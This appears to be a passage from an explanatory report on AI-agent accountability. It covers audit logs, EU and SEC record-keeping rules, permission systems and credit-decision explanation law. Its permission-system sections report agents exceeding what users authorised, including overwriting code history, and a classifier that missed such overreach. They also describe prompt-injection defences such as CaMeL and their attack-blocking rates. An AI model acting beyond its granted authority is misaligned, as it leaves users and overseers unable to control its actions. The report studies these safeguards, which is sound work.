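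The code scan is the weakest evidence. The team's own tool, Agent Audit, examined six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan didn't measure what the projects log. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. Some of the projects are research code, such as a simulation of human behaviour, whose developers had little reason to prepare for an audit. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects, but the raw total of 617 is of little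 use as evidence.

The test of enforcement is more useful. Aegis, also the team's own software, checks each tool call after the model chooses it and before it runs. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, looks for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also produces signed, hash-chained records. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

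At 8.3 milliseconds per call, a task with 100 tool calls would take less than a second longer. The paper's abstract attributes this delay to checking and recording together, but the paper's list of components doesn't explicitly include signing or storing the record. The test ran calls one at a time, so it can't show what happens when thousands of agents write to the same log.

To recover attribution when names and logs are gone, the researchers tested a method that slightly biases a model's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the right registry can then estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. With groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution of text to agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while rival methods reached at most 4.2%.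 Guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17–25% of the time, so this result is impressive only if the measure is much stricter than naming the right agent, as the rivals' near-zero scores suggest.

A developer has to build the word-choice signal into the agents before anything goes wrong. The method doesn't show whether the agents followed a rule, so it can't replace a log. Nian and colleagues developed all three tools, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet done a complete audit of one deployed system.

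### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

The EU AI Act requires any system it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The log must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, follow it after its release, and monitor it in use. These purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affected, and Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering.

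The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider (the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name) has considerable freedom to decide which events are relevant.

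Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* text places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under Article 21, a competent authority can see a provider's logs if it makes a reasoned request, so the authority could serve as a forum in Bovens's sense. The duties in Articles 19 and 21 remain in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act after the July 2026 changes. Those changes postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

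Standards bodies are still writing the technical details. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that meet it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough about how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass that check even if its log omitted which employee had asked for a particular refund. In other respects, the draft goes further than the Act. It requires the provider to ensure that, if a harm is irreversible, logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which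 could take much longer than six months. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log could record that a required approval never came. This partly addresses the problem of missing entries, which a hash chain can't solve.

The European draft refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes logging for AI systems in general. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. The German standards body, DIN, already refers to the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its *Artificial intelligence* page, but still lists the German version as a final draft.

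VDE, a German engineering association, summarizes an earlier draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), which gives some idea of the contents. Systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Error entries would cover failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, the kinds of steps that Nian and colleagues found agent tools rarely represent. User identities would appear only where privacy allows. The draft offers a sample structure that firms can adapt, not a fixed format. Two firms could therefore both comply even if no single program could read both their logs, whereas a tool interface such as MCP would be useless if each firm chose its own format.

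### Broker-dealer records under SEC Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated electronic records for much longer. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. For about 25 years from 1997, the rule required firms that kept the required records electronically to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

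Write once, read many (WORM) storage suits an archive better than a working system. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many firms ran their business on databases that changed constantly, so some kept a separate system for the regulator. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) noted that broker-dealers had long seen little benefit in WORM records.

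In October 2022 the SEC voted to let firms instead keep their records in an ordinary system that allows changes, if it also keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The compliance date was 3 May 2023. According to FINRA (2022), the industry's self-regulatory body, the trail must include every modification and deletion. The firm must be able to re-create the original record even after someone has changed or erased it. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency's chair presented the change as a way to update the rule for modern technology.

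According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the new rule's audit trail applies to the itemised daily record of purchases and sales, but not to every update during the day. Under either option, the system must automatically verify that its records are complete.

The SEC stopped requiring one kind of storage because technology had changed, but it kept the duty to produce the original record. This duty fits the replacement test well, since the SEC would object if a firm switched to a faster trading system that kept no records. The hand-built part that met the duty was much easier to replace than the duty itself.

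### Does logging cost performance?

For most agents, logging probably adds little more than storage use and a small delay, like the one in the Aegis test. Nwodo and Garg warn that one task can produce dozens of calls, so a company has to build and load-test its logging as a serious service. This work costs money but doesn't make the agent worse at its task.

Many firms keep logs, but this is weak evidence that they would keep hand-built parts for accountability at the expense of performance. A firm gives up very little by keeping a log, and the log also helps its engineers recover from crashes and find faults.

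Logging can restrict how engineers build the system, because every action that matters has to pass through software that can record it. Direct tool calls are simple to log because each one is already a separate message with a name and arguments. If the model writes a script that makes 100 calls, a harness that logs only the model's output will record one script, so the sandbox or the tool servers have to log the individual calls. Command-line access is harder still, since one command can start programs that change files or contact other systems without notifying the harness. A company can let its agents use scripts and command lines and still keep a full log, but it has to control the environment in which they run.

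A strict log may also require the agent to wait until each entry is stored before it acts. Otherwise, a crash could leave a payment without a record. Waiting adds a short delay to each action and requires a decision about what the agent should do when the log is unavailable. A bank might reasonably stop all payments until the log returns, while a shop's recommendation agent could probably carry on.

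Requiring a readable record could slow agents down or reduce their accuracy much more if they worked better by exchanging internal numerical states than by exchanging text. An auditor could store those numbers and protect them with a hash chain, but still have no idea what one agent had asked another to do.

Privacy limits what firms can record. An investigator wants the full input and result of every action, but data-protection law pushes firms to collect and keep as little personal information as they can. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and cryptographic commitments, which can show, without revealing a whole record, that it hasn't changed. They haven't established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

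## Why do agents run under permission systems rather than their own judgement?

An audit log helps people work out afterwards what an agent did, while a permission system is software that decides beforehand which actions a user or program may take. In 2026, developers reported several cases of agents going beyond what anyone had authorised, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes some from the company's internal incident log. A better model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would eventually make the permission system unnecessary.

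### One request, step by step

Access control means deciding who may do what to which records or services. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. When a user lets an agent act for them, the agent has delegated authority, which should cover only part of what the user may do.

Suppose an employee called Maya asks an agent to book her a return train to Leeds next Tuesday for no more than £120. The agent calls a booking service that her employer pays for.

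| Step | What the software checks | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Maya signs in | Who she is | She is an employee |
| Company rules | What she may do herself | Book her own travel, up to £300 |
| Maya instructs the agent | That the grant is no wider than her own authority | Rail to Leeds, Tuesday, £120, expires that evening |
| The agent sends a request | Which agent is asking, for whom, and under which grant | The travel agent, for Maya |
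| The service receives it | Whether this exact booking fits the grant | It sells a £96 ticket and refuses a £140 one |

A gateway in front of the service can do part of this work, but Nwodo and Garg treat its check as a coarse filter. The gateway can use the identity and the tool's name to confirm that Maya's agent may use the booking tool. The service still has to check the date and price. Whichever refuses a request should log the refusal. The agent never needs the company's payment card, for the same reason that Managed Agents keeps credentials in a vault.

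*Artificial Id* (2026) points out that an agent with standing instructions chooses many of its own actions, so a valid credential alone is poor evidence that the user authorised a particular one. The service also needs to know which agent acted and which part of the user's grant covered the action.

Agents often pass work to other agents, and the authority should narrow each time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes an agent's scope as four sets: the resources it may use ($R$), the types of action it may take ($A$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$) and the combinations of actions it may not perform ($X$). When one agent delegates to another, software outside both models combines their scopes:

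$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{first}} \cap R_{\text{second}} \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{first}} \cup X_{\text{second}}$$

The sets $A$ and $D$ shrink in the same way as $R$, so the second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition from either. Suppose Maya's agent may search for and book trains, and it asks for help from a second agent whose role is to search for any kind of transport. The second agent may then search for trains, but it can't look up flights or buy anything. Muruaga proves that the potential damage can't grow along such a chain, as long as each agent also inherits the amount already used up. Otherwise, two agents could each spend Maya's £120.

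### Once per session or every time

The simplest permission system checks a user's authority when a session starts and relies on the result for every later request. This takes little computation and works fairly well for a person who makes a few requests and then signs out.

An agent may keep working for hours, and its permission can be withdrawn in that time. If Maya starts hers at 9:00 and her manager cancels the trip at 10:00, a service that checked permission only at the start will still sell the agent a ticket at 10:30. A service that checks every request will find that the grant no longer exists and refuse. The July 2026 revision of MCP pushes companies towards checking every request, because it removed the sessions in which some of them stored the result of an earlier check. The identifiers that replaced sessions need checking too. If a request names a shopping basket, the service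 has to confirm that the caller is entitled to it, or anyone who obtains the identifier could use the basket.

Checking each request on its own still misses some violations. Maya's limit allows one £80 ticket but not two. An agent allowed both to read confidential documents and to email outsiders could send those documents out of the company. Muruaga's system therefore keeps a history of the session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. It also checks whether an action is relevant to the task the user declared at the start, separately from whether the user is allowed to take it.

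Checks on every request also have to be fast. Nwodo and Garg warn that if the checks take more than a few milliseconds, teams will avoid them by giving the agent one broad, permanent credential. Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, though that was on an otherwise idle machine.

### Wise and authorised are different questions

Suppose the agent finds a fixed ticket for £119 and a flexible one for £125, but Maya hasn't agreed to spend £125. The flexible ticket may well be the better choice, and a model trained on enough bookings could become very good at judging this by predicting the likely results. That would help the agent use the authority it has, but it wouldn't authorise the agent to buy the £125 ticket, because authorisation depends on who granted what to whom.

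*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can technically do, the role its instructions describe and the authority it has. An instruction such as "never spend more than £120" is part of the role and makes overspending less likely, but the limit holds only if software outside the model enforces it.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) adds a mathematical argument for permission systems. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour will comply with a policy. But if a program has to declare each action in a fixed form, such as a rail booking for £96, software can always check the declaration against a list of granted permissions. The argument is good for narrow, well-described actions but much weaker for broad ones, because software can easily confirm that an agent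 has permission to run Python, and a Python program can do almost anything. The theorem also rules out only a perfect checker, so it doesn't show that a learned checker would make more mistakes than the people who write the rules.

A model could instead infer what the user would have allowed. People rely on this kind of inference all the time, and an assistant who asked about every £5 purchase would be useless. If the model's inferences were almost always right, Maya would rarely have reason to complain.

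Agents run under permission systems partly because instructions leave so much open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that "Handle my travel" doesn't settle a spending limit, acceptable airports, whether a non-refundable ticket is allowed or who may see identity documents. A model would have to guess all of these, and Maya might not have decided some of them herself.

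Maya's employer pays for the ticket, so its permission matters too, and even a perfect prediction of her wishes wouldn't show that the company had agreed. If the company disputes the charge, the booking service needs evidence that somebody approved it, and a model's estimate that Maya would probably have said yes is unlikely to be enough. Payment firms are already building ways to record such evidence. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction.

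The reply is much stronger once someone has granted discretion. If Maya told the agent to use its judgement up to £150, its choice of the flexible ticket would be both an inference and an authorised act. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) compares this to the way institutions approve rules instead of individual actions. The agent acts freely within the limit and asks when it reaches it. A model could learn to recognise the limit, and *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this by asking models whether to act, ask for authorisation, request missing information or refuse. But when the right answer is to ask for authorisation, only the user can give it.

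Hand-built permission systems depend on someone turning a request like "handle my travel" into limits, and if that person gets a limit wrong, the software will enforce the wrong limit every time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that formats for detailed grants already exist, and that the unsolved problem is connecting an ordinary-language task, a chain of agent decisions and a final action to a grant that software can enforce. A model could draft the limits, and a user who read and approved them would then have made a real grant.

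### What fixed limits cost in completed tasks

Google DeepMind's 2025 CaMeL design is the usual example of the drawbacks of fixed limits. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads outside material, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools, so text in an email can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check each call against rules before making it.

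This design lowers performance because the first model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. It also has to know in advance what form each tool's output will take. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add output descriptions to every tool to get reasonable scores.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used those descriptions to test five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from a benchmark called AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, and Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. The researchers conclude that stronger models tend to lose less. The evidence is mixed, since Fable 5 lost about as much as the average model, and GPT-5.5's loss is small enough to be noise with 112 tasks. They also ran CaMeL without any security rules, so these figures measure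 only the loss from separating planning from reading. A company that added rules would probably see a larger drop.

Other results for CaMeL are far worse. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29.9% of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel jobs, while the SecureClaw system and Progent, another rule-based design, each completed 60.8%. *SecureClaw* describes these as adapted runs, and it was comparing CaMeL with its own system. The scores differ so much from those of Peters-Gill and colleagues that they probably depend heavily on the set-up, so no single number is a good measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

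The performance lost also depends on the type of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a planner has to prepare for many more possible situations. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark. Muruaga's lighter system, which checks tool calls without planning everything in advance, lowered AgentDojo scores by 8.6 and 13.9 points in two settings.

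The strictness of a permission system's rules can matter as much as its design. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a system in which users write rules in a logic language, and every action is checked against those rules using the history of the run. A rule might block any message to an outsider that draws on both secret data and material from an untrusted source. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under one policy and 33.2% under a stricter one.

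Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think such comparisons are unfair to fixed limits. They accept that earlier work found losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo. But those studies made the restricted agent finish without any help and compared it with an unrestricted agent, as if a person had approved everything the unrestricted agent wanted to do. In products that require approval for important actions, a person has to be there. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted the tasks that each design could finish without asking anyone. These are their results for the model o3-mini:

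| Design | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| A person approves every important action | 24.3% |
| Software tracks untrusted data and asks only when a rule fails | 35.5% |
| Fides, which also hides untrusted data from the planner | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the planner the rules | 59.1% |

Prudentia also reduces the number of questions by letting one question cover several actions. If an email contains ten jobs, it can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving all ten actions.

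On this measure, the fixed rules improve performance, because they can show that many actions need no approval. But this result depends on the first row of the table, which assumes that the alternative is a careful person approving each action. A developer could use a learned checker instead. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a partly learned one that kept 95.1% of utility and blocked 94.3% of attacks, compared with 31.0% and 99.3% for CaMeL. The team that developed the checker reported these figures. If they are even roughly right, a firm that can tolerate a few more successful attacks has a strong reason to choose the learned checker.

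### Why users approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. This hand-built rule left the judgement to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

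Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also caught fewer as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

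A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A hand-built check that interrupts people dozens of times a day may therefore provide little protection, because they approve requests without reading them or turn the check off.

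### What Anthropic gave to a classifier and what it kept

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An update in October extended the change to most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a learned classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision.

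| Decision | What makes it in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | A fixed list allows it |
| Editing files inside the project | A fixed rule allows it |
| Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | The classifier, using criteria that people wrote |
| Sending code or secrets to outsiders | People wrote the ban, and the classifier recognises the cases |
| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | A fixed count returns decisions to the user |
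| Whether an organisation's staff can use auto mode | The organisation's administrators |

Anthropic replaced the prompt for routine approvals, which was working badly, with a classifier. This fits the replacement test fairly well, since the company kept the prompt only until something performed better. But the classifier doesn't sign users in, issue credentials or widen what a credential allows. If Maya's account can't delete the production database, the classifier's approval won't let her agent delete it. Google similarly recommends combining fixed controls for agents with defences that rely on a model's reasoning.

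The classifier also directly tests whether a model can infer what a user has authorised. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It sometimes treated a loosely related request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

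This is the kind of error we would expect if judging whether an action is wise differs from judging whether it is authorised, although 52 cases from one company can't establish a general pattern. People make the same error, and the testers' results suggest they make it more often when they are tired of prompts. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

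Under the written criteria, the classifier should treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it should not count a request that is merely related to an action as consent for it. The classifier is learned, but people at Anthropic decided what standard it applies, and customers can add their own prohibitions.

Someone also has to give the classifier its authority. When a company's administrator turns on auto mode, a particular person has delegated the approvals and can explain why. Anthropic initially left the mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. It notified individual subscribers who had never chosen a setting and switched them automatically, which is a much weaker form of consent. For high-stakes changes to systems in use, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

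## Does the law require readable rules, or only reasons for a decision?

A company can decide for itself whether a classifier approves its coding agent's actions. A bank has less freedom when it refuses someone a loan, because the law gives the applicant and the regulator rights over the decision. The law usually doesn't require the bank to use rules a person can read, although people often assume it does. The bank can therefore replace a readable formula with a learned model if it still meets its legal duties.

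| Legal duty | Example | Can a firm use a model that nobody can read? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the method | US organ-allocation policy, insurance rate filings | Rarely, because outsiders have to review the method |
| Give reasons for a decision | US credit denials | Yes, if it can still state the reasons accurately |
| Meet a standard for results | The ban on unjustified discriminatory effects in US housing | Yes, if the results pass |

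### Duties to disclose the method

The US transplant network decides which patients are offered donated organs first. Federal regulations require it to rank patients by objective and measurable medical criteria as far as possible, and to let the public comment on proposed policies. Its liver policy includes the main formula, MELD, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within about three months without a transplant. The inputs are the patient's sex and a few blood test results, so a doctor can check the score with a calculator. If the transplant network wanted to replace MELD with a neural network, it would have to change the policy publicly.

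MELD must be published, but the law doesn't require it to be built by hand. People chose the measurements and the form of the equation, and statisticians estimated the weights from patient records. MELD is therefore an interpretable model, a learned component in a form that people can read.

Most US states require insurers to file at least some of their rates with a state regulator. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, goes further by requiring the insurance commissioner to approve property and casualty rates before insurers use them, and by letting the public inspect the filings. It also sets part of the formula for car insurance, more clearly than any other law discussed here. Insurers must base premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. An insurer that discovered a better predictor of accidents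 couldn't simply give it more weight than the safety record.

### What a US lender must tell a rejected applicant

Credit law is different. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be "specific" and cover the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't just say the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal policies.

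The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough, the notice must include "age of automobile".

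The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. This duty also doesn't require it to reveal the weights, the pass mark or the points, so many applicants will learn which factors hurt them without seeing the rule.

A lender doesn't need a written scoring rule. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons given must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. If an application passes the scoring stage but the officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

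Regulation B favours systems fitted to data in its rules on age. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from April, repeats that only "empirically derived" and statistically sound scoring systems may use age as a predictive factor, and then not to the disadvantage of elderly applicants. Regulation B treats every other system as judgmental and restricts its use of age much more. A lender must also keep checking that its scoring system still predicts risk. A points table that a manager made up from experience wouldn't qualify, even if it were easy to read.

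### How a lender draws reasons from a points table

Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant called Ruth scores 170. The commentary describes two acceptable ways for the lender to choose the reasons it gives her for the denial. It can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors where she fell furthest below that average.

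| Factor | Ruth | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 65 | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 45 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 42 | 10 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Age of automobile | 30 | 27 | 28 | -3 | -2 |
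| Total | 170 | 205 | 235 | 35 | 65 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares Ruth with people who just passed, it will report her card balances and her short credit history. If it compares her with everyone, it will report her payment record and her card balances. Both notices would satisfy the regulation, so even a readable formula doesn't produce a single correct list of reasons. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to Ruth, because matching them on the two reported factors would give her exactly the 30 points she needs.

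Any other method is acceptable if it gives results "substantially similar" to either of these. In all cases, a clerk could do the work by subtraction.

### How a lender would draw reasons from a complex model

A neural network or a large set of decision trees has no column of points. It may use hundreds of inputs, and each input's effect often depends on the others. Suppose the lender switches to such a model, keeps the same scale, and Ruth again scores 170.

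The lender can test the model by replacing Ruth's data with values typical of people who narrowly passed. Changing only her card balances raises her score from 170 to 180, and changing only her credit history raises it to 175. Changing both raises it to 200, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The card balances therefore add 10 points if the lender changes them first and 25 if it changes them second.

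A common solution, which comes from game theory, is the Shapley value. It averages an input's effect over every order in which the lender could make the changes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\pi$ ranges over their possible orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs changed before input $i$, and $v$ is the model's score after those changes. For Ruth, card balances get 17.5 points (the average of 10 and 25) and credit history gets 12.5 (the average of 5 and 20), which add up to the 30 points she lacked. Card balances have the larger share, so they become her first reason.

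There is a decent legal argument for this approach. In an ordinary points table, the order of the changes doesn't matter, so the calculation gives the same shortfalls as the commentary's subtraction. For a complex model, though, the lender can't easily show that the results are "substantially similar" to those of the approved methods, because those methods need separate points for each factor. With hundreds of inputs, there are also far too many orders to try, so software has to estimate the average. Somebody must then translate the inputs into reasons that an applicant can understand.

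A lender that relies on a post-hoc explanation has to know that it is accurate. An explanation that names the wrong factor breaches Regulation B even if the model predicted the applicant's risk correctly. Ticking the closest reason on a sample form doesn't satisfy the rule either if that reason isn't the actual one.

### The withdrawn circular and the April 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these duties to complex models. It concluded that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

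The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms and dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal didn't change the duty to give reasons, because the circular interpreted a regulation and commentary that both remain in place. Neither contains an exception for complicated technology, so a court could still reach the circular's conclusion.

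Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would treat a model that nobody can read, and some may reasonably guess that the present CFPB is less likely to bring a case over one. But rejected applicants can also sue, and the court decisions quoted in the circular on the purpose of the notice came from private lawsuits.

The April 2026 rule concerns the results of lending policies rather than the reasons given for decisions. For decades, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. A lender could break the law, even without intending to discriminate, if a neutral-looking policy disadvantaged a protected group much more than others, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful one couldn't reasonably serve as well. The new rule removes this test. Neutral criteria are now a problem under Regulation B only if a lender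 designs or applies them as stand-ins for characteristics such as race, intending to advantage or disadvantage people.

This rule also left the duty to give reasons unchanged. It doesn't amend section 1002.9, and its new commentary on special credit programmes still tells lenders to notify rejected applicants under that section. The National Consumer Law Center strongly opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notices among the parts that remain untouched.

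The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing campaigners and others are challenging it in court, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the judge to suspend it, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

A lender that operates across the country still can't safely ignore the effects of its model. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and that many states have similar laws for other credit. The law firm Steptoe cites a 2025 settlement in Massachusetts with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

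Giving reasons for individual decisions is a poor replacement for testing the results of many decisions. Courts have described the notice as a way to discourage discrimination, teach applicants about credit and let them correct mistakes. It does the last two fairly well. But an applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against her can't tell whether that factor excludes one group far more than another, because she can't compare her decision with many others.

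From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A bank could meet the duties to show data and correct errors with a model that nobody can read.

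### What EU courts count as an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that firms make solely by automated means and that significantly affect people. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The first major credit case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

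In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have to give an explanation that only the scoring company could provide, and the scoring company would have no duty to provide it. US law instead leaves the duty with the lender. Under Regulation B, a lender that buys in a score must still state its own reasons for refusing credit, and passing on the key factors behind the score isn't enough.

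In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

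This ruling makes it hard to argue that EU law requires a readable formula. A firm could disclose every parameter of its model and still fail to explain the decision. Firms can also test how changes to someone's data affect the output of almost any model, much as Ruth's lender did, so the law leaves room for complex models. A simple formula still makes it much easier to explain a decision honestly.

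Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

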